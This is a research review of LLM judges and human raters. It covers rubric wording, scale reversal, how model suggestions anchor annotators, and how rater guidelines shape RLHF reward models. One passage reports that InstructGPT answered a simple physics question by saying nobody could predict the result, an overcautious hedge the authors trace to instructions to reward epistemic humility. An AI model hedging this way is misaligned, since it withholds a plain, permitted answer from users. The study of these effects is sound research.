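Models can also give very different answers to identically worded questions depending on how many they receive at once. In their second test, Huynh and colleagues used 250 responses that three experts had graded on how well each followed a user's instructions. The experts had answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description, and had given it an overall score from 1 to 5.

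GPT-4o's tau with the experts rose from 0.167 when it received all the questions about a response in one request to 0.464 when it received them one at a time. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445. The questions and the experts' answers were the same in both conditions. When the models answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression of a response influences the later answers.

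For the overall score, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 without sample responses. The researchers compared this score with the experts' overall scores instead of their yes-or-no answers, so the result doesn't necessarily make overall scoring the better method. Agreement also depended heavily on whether the experts agreed with each other. Tau was 0.792 for responses to which all three gave the same score and 0.220 for those to which all three gave different scores.

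Other researchers have found the same weakness in judging many criteria at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In the *RubricEval* (2026) experiments, judging one item at a time also worked better than judging a whole checklist. The effect may matter less in some newer systems. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive models from 2026 on nine sets of human-graded material and reached the same main conclusions whether the models judged criteria one at a time or all together.

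### How much a full rubric adds

If shared wording made a model judge like people, giving it their guidelines should bring its grades much closer to theirs. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight datasets with human ratings, covering 34 criteria from fluency to empathy. It compared four levels of instruction. At the lowest level, the model received no grading prompt, and the researchers used its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, as the grade. At the second, they asked the model to score "quality", and at the third they added the name of the criterion. At the fourth, they gave it the full rubric from the human annotators' guidelines, which also defined the criterion and described each score.

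The table shows the average correlation with human ratings for four of the models.

| Model | "Quality" only | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

The three prompts gave average correlations of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 across the six models that the team tested with all of them. For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six, naming the criterion helped far more than adding the annotators' full definition, which made almost no further difference. Phi-3 did worse with the definition.

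The full rubric helped most with less familiar qualities. For one collection of stories, rated on criteria such as how well a story obeys common sense, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.273 when the prompt gave only the criterion's name to 0.340 when it gave the full rubric. For fluency, the correlation was about 0.31 with every prompt, while perplexity alone reached 0.43. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that capable models already have a sense of good writing that matches people's. A model can therefore agree with human raters on fluency without using the rubric they share.

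Correlation may understate the rubric's effect because, as with tau, a uniform shift in the grades doesn't change it. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of detailed criteria.

Breaking criteria into a checklist has also had mixed results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of generating checklists with eight models as judges. They first had each model judge every item ten times without a checklist, then supplied one only where its verdicts varied. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of method and model when the models chose the better of two answers, but in none when they scored answers from 1 to 5.

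Many of the checklist items that did not improve agreement closely resembled items that people had written. So a criterion can seem reasonable to people and still have little to do with the overall scores they give. Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that the human scores may be inconsistent.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When LLM judges disagree, one natural response is to clarify the unclear parts of the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also brings the judges' grades closer to people's. They started from the guidelines that human annotators had used for three datasets: news summaries, replies in general-topic conversations, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians have also graded.

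An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the guidelines for the summaries and the general conversations into short clauses but left HealthBench's 34 official criteria as they were. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then marked a small set of items against every clause. Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often the judges disagreed. They gave the editor the disputed items and the judges' reasons, and had it rewrite the most disputed clauses, up to half of the clauses for each quality. Where possible, each new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. Nobody used human grades to choose or rewrite a clause.

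Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite an equal number of clauses picked at random from those it had not selected. If rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement more than rewriting the random ones, the choice of clauses must have mattered. The table gives the results for news summaries.

| Rubric | Alpha among the judges | Tau with human experts |
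|---|---|---|
| Annotators' guidelines | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, with a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.092. Alpha was 0.074 higher than with the random rewrites. But agreement between the judges' average score and the experts (tau) changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021. That interval is compatible with a small gain or a small loss in agreement with the experts, but not with a gain as large as GPT-4o's rise in tau on word choice.

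Han and Kim plausibly suggest that the editor knew where the judges disagreed but not which reading the experts had used. Suppose a clause requires a summary to be "well organised". Some judges might accept any logical order, while others want the order of the original article. A rewrite that requires the article's order will make the judges agree, even if the experts accepted any logical order. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

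Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so the rewrites might have suited them in particular. But the gain was not confined to Claude models. Average agreement (a weighted kappa) rose from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small judges from different companies, only one of them a Claude model, and from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges.

Neither of the other datasets met Han and Kim's preset threshold, a gain of 0.05 in alpha. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the judgments. Alpha rose by 0.027 on the general conversations, but several of their criteria had already produced high agreement. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after the random rewrites, though the interval for each difference included zero.

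A clearer codebook brought people and most of the recent models closer together in Nakamura and colleagues' Cold War task. Unlike Han and Kim's experts, who never saw the new clauses, the people in that task relabelled the texts using the clearer codebook.

### Scores that depend on a rubric's wording

Researchers can also test whether a model follows a rubric by changing the rubric's numbers but not its meaning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and then converted the scores back. A model that follows the descriptions should give the same score after conversion as it gave with the original rubric. Since models don't always give the same score twice, the team also ran the original rubric twice to measure that variation.

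On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score on 90% of repeats, but on only 65% of items when the scale was reversed. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. In 30 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, reversing the scale lowered consistency by more than two percentage points beyond ordinary variation.

Agreement with people did not reliably show which models followed the descriptions. Among the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 agreed best with the human ratings but was also the most affected by the reversal on news summaries. It repeated its own score on 98% of items but matched that score on only 81% after the reversal. People might also make mistakes on a reversed scale, since 5 usually means "best", but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

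In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on individual rubric criteria from HealthBench and a research benchmark, without showing it the conversations or the answers. It predicted better than chance whether an LLM judge had passed an answer. Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, and anyone could guess that more answers will fail them, so this result alone isn't evidence of bias.

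In their second, more informative experiment, Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but faulty reversals may still account for some of the failures. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small, and rather old by 2026.

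Newer judges can still misapply negative criteria. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion under which an answer passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that an answer consisting of questions should fail, but then recorded a pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the answer but gave no explanation. A person would probably see that the answer fails, though double negatives on forms can confuse people too.

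A rubric that lists several qualities without ranking them may not determine a winner, for example when one answer is more complete and the other more concise. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria for pairs of answers. They instructed the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to count which answer won on more criteria.

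Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made no mistakes on pairs where the rule gave a clear result. But among 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices stayed the same. All 577 favoured the answer that won more criteria, although the prompt had banned choosing a winner that way.

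Reasoning first nearly eliminated the problem, with only two violations in 9,720 judgments in a separate test of three models. But reasoning can't supply a priority between criteria that the rubric omits. When the prompt did not specify how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without stating what priority it had used. If a human rater picks the same winner, they agree because they share a priority that the rubric didn't provide.

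### People with a rubric tuned on models

None of these experiments changed the instructions that people read, so we can only infer from them how people would grade with a model's rubric. Sample essays with human scores would probably help new human graders as well as GPT-4o, since anyone can learn from them how earlier graders judged. A rubric rewritten to make models agree is riskier, because it may contain an interpretation the original raters did not share.

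Suppose that LLM judges and experts pass or fail 100 summaries and disagree on 20, all because they interpret one clause of the rubric differently. An editor then writes the judges' interpretation into the rubric. New human raters who follow it perfectly will agree with the judges on all 100 summaries, but the judges will still agree with the experts on only 80. A validation study that used the new raters would therefore report agreement 20 percentage points higher than one that used the experts, even though the judges' verdicts were the same.

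Giving people a rubric tuned on models may raise or lower their agreement with the model, depending on how closely the model follows it. If the model doesn't follow a reversed scale or a negative criterion, people who apply it as written might disagree with the model more than if they had relied on their own sense of quality.

It would be useful to know which of these happens in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. Their LLM judges used rubrics the researchers had written, while the human raters had used each dataset's own instructions. On all seven datasets with rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The gap between human and LLM scores was largest on essays by English learners. The human labels were in the top two of five levels for 36.3% of the judgments, but none of the three LLM judges used those levels for more than 4.2%.

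The raters may have followed conventions that the researchers' rubrics left out. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one result counts against it. With the same rubric texts, Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, exactly matched the human labels on the essays 51.0% of the time, nearly as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%). However, the Decider's training data included human ratings from another of the datasets, so it may have learned something about how people grade from those ratings.

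Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges' texts to untrained human readers but have not yet done so. If those readers also avoided the top levels, the rubric would be the likely cause. If they graded like the original raters, the low scores would more likely come from a tendency the models share.

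## Experiments that show human raters the model's answers

People who can see a model's verdict on an item can accept it instead of reaching their own, as they would have to with only the model's rubric. Showing people the answers should therefore move their judgments towards the model's more than sharing the instructions does. It is also common practice, because correcting a model's labels seems quicker than labelling from scratch. Experiments on this practice suggest how much a model's answers can shift people's judgments, including those of people who already have its criteria.

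### Correcting a parser's output

A parser is a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence. It identifies which word each word depends on and how the two are related, such as by subject or object. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when people correct a parser's output to make the standard that parsers are judged against.

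Five MIT students with months of training and practice worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly gave every student a different job. One analysed the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed that analysis, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. They also had to mark each word as approved or corrected, so they couldn't accept a mistake by doing nothing.

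This produced three standards for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-made standard. Against each of the other two standards, the parser that had supplied the first draft scored three or four points higher, so the choice of draft determined which parser looked better.

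A parser might deserve some of its higher score, because its draft can alert people to mistakes they would have made on their own. To check this, the fifth student ranked the competing analyses without knowing their source. When the analyses disagreed about which word depends on which, the human-made standard ranked higher than the corrected Turbo output in 64% of cases and higher than the corrected RBG output in 61%. The corrected drafts were judged worse on balance, but better in more than a third of the disagreements.

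The harm came mostly from mistakes that only one parser made. The judges preferred the human-made version 78% to 81% of the time when a student had approved an analysis that only one parser gave, compared with 58% for dependencies and 52% for relations when both parsers gave the same analysis.

Each parser also scored two or three points higher on the other parser's corrected output than on the human-made standard. If language models share tendencies, validating one model against labels that people made by correcting another model's output may also overstate its agreement with people.

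A shared draft can raise agreement among people too. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags.

### One set of labels, with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online annotators for a larger experiment on a more subjective task. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators ticked any of 20 labels that applied to a quote, such as "Employers" or "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

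One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighted options on the form itself. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. People followed the suggestions even when they weren't told that the tags came from AI.

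GPT-4's measured performance rose as well. The researchers measured it with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model also gave. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both shares are high. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from differences in the people's labels. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1 and its suggestions, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

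The suggestions could also change what someone would conclude from the conversations. The unassisted group applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes, while the group with the plain list applied it to 19. That moved the label from the rarest of three personal motives to joint second.

Rushing does not explain these results. People with suggestions took longer per quote (66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds with none), though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed the comprehension questions about as often as the unassisted group.

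Before people saw any of GPT-4's answers, the overlap was only 40%, even though both had the same labels and definitions. Their full instructions differed, however. People had to spend at least three minutes reading a codebook with sample quotes, and then answered seven questions about each quote, one for each theme. GPT-4's prompt listed the labels and definitions and asked for a "comprehensive set of thematic labels" in a single reply, which may have encouraged it to give more labels than people did. The codebook also has a misplaced example, since its sample quote for fear of the virus is about a church that helped someone find childcare.

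The 40% therefore doesn't measure how closely people would match GPT-4 if they worked from its whole prompt. Majority voting also exaggerates the change in individual judgments. Suppose five people each independently accept a suggested label with a probability of 45%. A majority will then accept it about 41% of the time. If each person's probability rises by 25 percentage points, to 70%, the majority's acceptance rate rises by about 43 points, to 84%.

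### Policy experts and professional assessors

Crowdworkers may follow suggestions because they know little about the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four experts in international policy analyse interviews about AI policy in India.

In the main comparison, the experts and GPT-4 assigned topics to each paragraph from the same list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview without seeing GPT-4's labels and a different interview with them displayed. Every interview had one expert in each condition. The table gives each expert's kappa with GPT-4.

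| Expert | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Fourth | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 |

As in the New York study, people and the model used the same list of labels throughout, and agreement rose sharply once people saw the model's answers. The average is more reliable than any single row, because each row compares two different interviews. The third expert may have resisted the suggestions, or the interview with suggestions may have been harder. With only four experts and four interviews, the size of the effect is uncertain.

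The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96, excluding one expert who had been interrupted. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The study had no independent judges like Berzak's, though, so it can't show how often the experts were right to follow GPT-4.

An earlier stage of the study tested what happens when a model supplies the list of topics. Two experts received GPT-4's list of 22 topics, along with interviews it had labelled, and two worked unaided. The pair with GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and settled on 12, while the unaided pair settled on 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics missing from GPT-4's list. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although few paragraphs mentioned it. If all four had started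 from GPT-4's list, they might never have added this topic, and no later measure of agreement would have shown that it was missing.

Professional raters' corrections do not necessarily bring a model's results closer to independent human judgment either. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared ways of judging whether passages found by search systems were relevant to a query. In one condition, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged every passage themselves. In another, the researchers first removed the passages that an LLM tool called UMBRELA had labeled irrelevant, and the assessors then edited the tool's labels for the rest.

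The aim was to measure how well each search system performed, and UMBRELA's unedited labels already gave results close to those of the fully manual method. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports that having people work with the tool did not appear to bring the results any closer. The assessors may have left most labels unchanged, or their changes may have cancelled out across systems. They also could not restore relevant passages that the tool had wrongly discarded.

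### When people reject suggestions

People do reject many suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to label German tweets by whether they supported measures against the pandemic, opposed them, commented neutrally or were unrelated. One group of seven saw no suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets that four experts had labelled. A third started with the same suggestions, but in the second round the researchers retrained the model on each student's labels as that student worked.

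The second group accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. The third group accepted 68% and then 69%. The students evidently did not come to trust the model more. Students in the second group changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated", often where the model had apparently reacted to a single word. One such tweet joked that a Hamburg bar had taken extraordinary measures by finally fitting a working lock on its door.

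These acceptance rates seem reasonable for a model that was right about 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets held back from its training. But the students could have accepted some wrong labels and rejected some right ones, and the researchers couldn't check this because they had no expert labels for the new tweets. The researchers also excluded a student from the third group who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything.

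The researchers had expert labels for 60 of the tweets. On these, students without suggestions had a kappa of 0.48 with one another and gave the experts' label 71% of the time. Students who saw suggestions had a kappa of 0.78 and gave the experts' label 91% of the time, so the suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy. However, these tweets came from the set that the researchers had used to build the model, and 97% of its suggestions for them were correct. The result therefore can't show how well students would have resisted incorrect suggestions.

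In *Bias in the Loop*, a different team (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people resist bad advice, using suggestions that were wrong on purpose. The researchers showed 2,784 online participants tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", but they had chosen the figures themselves. Participants decided whether each figure was correct.

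| Mistake in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, so people can accept an answer that violates the criteria even when the criteria are in view. The suggestions may not have caused all of these mistakes. Some of the tables were hard to interpret, and people without suggestions might have made many of the same mistakes, but the experiment had no such group for comparison.

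Participants who had viewed AI more favourably in a survey a week earlier accepted more incorrect suggestions. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect had no clear effect on how participants treated the rest, and neither did a bonus for accuracy. When participants had to supply the right figure for any suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. So a form that makes disagreeing more work can raise agreement with the model without changing anyone's opinion.

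Wrong suggestions can also mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists saw suggestions in both cases, so these gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

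### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could measure the benefit and the harm separately because one group worked unaided. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI assistant that searches the web to check facts, then had online participants judge whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Participants who always followed it on these sentences would have been right only 60.5% of the time.

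Participants who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, were right 79.3% of the time on sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided participants. On sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. Only the first gain was statistically significant, so the evidence helped where the assistant was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong.

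Participants who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence scored 86% where the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided participants where it was wrong. Showing the verdict on its own did not significantly reduce accuracy, but showing it with the assistant's confidence did, even though that confidence was low for all of these sentences.

In a later round, participants from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided participants.

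Splitting the items this way would also be a good test of shared instructions. If a model's prompt helps people judge better, they should become more accurate on both the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong. If the prompt draws them towards the model, they should become more accurate on the items it gets right and less accurate on those it gets wrong. Overall human–model agreement could rise in either case. The test needs a trustworthy answer for each item, which Jain and colleagues had because skilled raters had checked the sentences beforehand.

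### Keeping the answers out of sight

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored participants' work using the same rubrics as the LLM judge, without seeing its scores. Their average scores were lower than the judge's, whether the work was produced with GPT or Claude models. If they had seen the judge's scores, this difference might not have appeared.

Agreement is harder to interpret when people review a model's labels. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two of the authors "audited" GPT-5.4-mini's labels for research ideas, and their average kappas with the model were 0.81 to 0.93. These figures are impressive if the two chose their own labels before looking at the model's. If they read the model's labels first, Choi's results suggest that their agreement could have been much lower had they labeled the ideas blind.

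*ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system in which experts edit a model's assessments of bias in clinical trials. The researchers can count the edits, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from the count how much the model influenced the answers that experts did not change.

A compromise is to show people the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what texts reveal about their speakers, did this, and could therefore measure agreement from the first answers and still use the model to find clues the annotators had missed. In one text, an Italian speaker remarked that something did not look vegetarian, and only the model's answer treated this as a clue to the speaker's diet.

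### Examples that contain the model's scores

If a model's instructions contain some of its answers, raters who are given those instructions will see those answers even if researchers hide the rest. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a prompt of this kind. Before the model scores a set of responses, the researchers have it score another example from the same category once, then insert that example and its score into the prompt to anchor the model's use of the scale. A person who graded from the same prompt would see one of the model's scores before giving any.

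People who used Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics would also learn some of the LLM judges' verdicts along with the criteria, because many of the new clauses came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

A few scored examples can matter more than the written criteria, at least for models. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human marks for a set of essays averaged 66.3, while AI marks averaged 52.4 without a marking scheme and 53.6 with one. When the researchers added five essays with human marks, the AI average rose to 64.0. They excluded those five essays from the comparison so that the results would not include marks the models could simply repeat.

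In that study, human marks influenced the models. If a model's marks influence people in the same way, showing human markers five essays marked by an AI could make them grade more like it, even if they never see its marks for the essays they are grading. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same criteria and sample essays, but showing one group the model's marks on the samples and the other group independent human marks. If the first group agrees more with the model on new essays, the sample marks are the cause, because the rest of the instructions are the same.

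## Rater instructions in the collection of training feedback

The experiments so far compare what people and models read just before they grade. A model may also have learned guidelines during training from the judgments of people who followed them. It could then agree with new raters who have those guidelines, even if its own prompt doesn't include the guidelines.

This can happen through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps:

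1. People rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness.
2. If more than one person ranked an output, the developers combine the rankings, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces outputs with higher scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. Their reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

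P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters are expected to prefer A 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, they are expected to prefer it 88% of the time. The guidelines don't appear in this formula, but they influence the choices that the reward model learns to predict. Suppose that guidelines favouring caution lead raters to choose the more cautious of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model will learn to score cautious answers about one point higher, and the language model will become more cautious.

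Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect InstructGPT hedges partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. New raters given the same instruction might also like the answer, and they would then agree with the reward model because of the instruction.

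Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, so they had not just learned the habits of particular raters. But all the groups worked on the same project with the same guidance from the researchers. The small gap could mean that the models learned the guidelines, or that they learned tastes most people share.

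A classifier can learn whatever categories its labelers used, even without being given the definitions. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values, such as "Information Seeking" and "Duty & Accountability", and used them to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's published preference data. After several rounds of discussion and practice, five coders reached an alpha of 0.85 on 200 items. The team trained a classifier on only the texts and labels, then checked 500 of its results by hand and judged 84% correct.

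### Three early projects

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks, though they didn't apply the cutoff rigidly. They also wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

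The instructions for the final evaluation defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and explained how to choose between them. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. But raters could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. The researchers had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data.

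InstructGPT's training data was collected with helpfulness as the top priority, but its evaluators had different priorities. They still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, so its advantage didn't depend on evaluators putting helpfulness first. But GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked, and a comparison with a closer competitor might have shown an effect of the changed priorities.

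Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some chose the more helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", and selected them for the quality and variety of their conversations, without testing agreement.

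Even these crowdworkers had some guidance. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters narrower questions about DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, such as whether it had broken the specific rule "Do not offer financial advice". A rater can apply that rule without deciding what makes a reply harmful in general, although some cases will still be borderline, such as an explanation of how pensions work.

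OpenAI and Anthropic both reported how often raters made the same choice. The last column of the table corrects these rates for guessing between two answers and ignores ties.

| Raters compared | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors who passed the screening | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT contractors hired without screening | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

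The projects differed in too many other ways to credit OpenAI's detailed instructions for the higher agreement. OpenAI's figures compare contractors with one another, while Anthropic's compares crowdworkers with researchers, and the crowdworkers might have agreed more among themselves. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies in open-ended conversations, while most of OpenAI's material came from requests that its customers had submitted. Bai and colleagues suspect that the roughly 320 comparisons behind their figure were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

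Screening doesn't explain OpenAI's higher figures either, since the unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did. Researchers don't necessarily agree more often than contractors. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Anthropic's reward model was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices and, as expected, agreed with them more often than the researchers did. More surprisingly, the largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many people's choices may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes. A model trained on raters' choices can therefore match someone else's standard better than the raters do.

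### What the raters are for

Whether developers should want raters to agree depends on the raters' role. The philosopher Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers don't have time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, with authority to decide how the system should behave.

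| Raters' role | A question that suits it | Should raters agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Is this answer true, given what you know? | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Not necessarily |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not necessarily |

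Detailed shared instructions suit the first role best. If the developers have a policy, they want everyone to apply it the same way. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. An LLM judge that agrees with people under the same policy is working as intended, at least if both interpret the policy correctly.

Shared instructions can defeat the other purposes. Suppose a representative group of citizens is asked to decide how much risk a chatbot should accept to be helpful. If the developers give them the judge's rubric, which already ranks safety above helpfulness, the citizens have little left to decide. They may then agree with the judge more because they are no longer making the decision themselves.

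On questions of fact, whether giving raters the model's instructions makes them grade like the model depends on what the instructions contain. A rubric can define what counts as a dangerous error about a medicine and still leave a pharmacist free to judge whether the dose is right. If the rubric also gives the dose, the pharmacist's agreement with the model is no longer independent evidence about the dose.

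Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and its creators similarly write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne classifies Anthropic's project and Sparrow as evidence. The label fits Anthropic's hope for a "wisdom of the crowd", but Sparrow is harder to classify. Its raters gave evidence of whether a reply had broken a rule, but the choice of rules determined what that evidence was about. Coyne similarly argues that in Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model applies written principles to outputs, the designers who choose the principles extend their own preferences, whatever the model contributes when it applies them.

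Coyne also argues that unclear instructions can lead raters to take on different roles. Given InstructGPT's instructions to judge whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one contractor might judge by company policy, another by public opinion and a third by their own values. This may partly explain why agreement among raters is often low.

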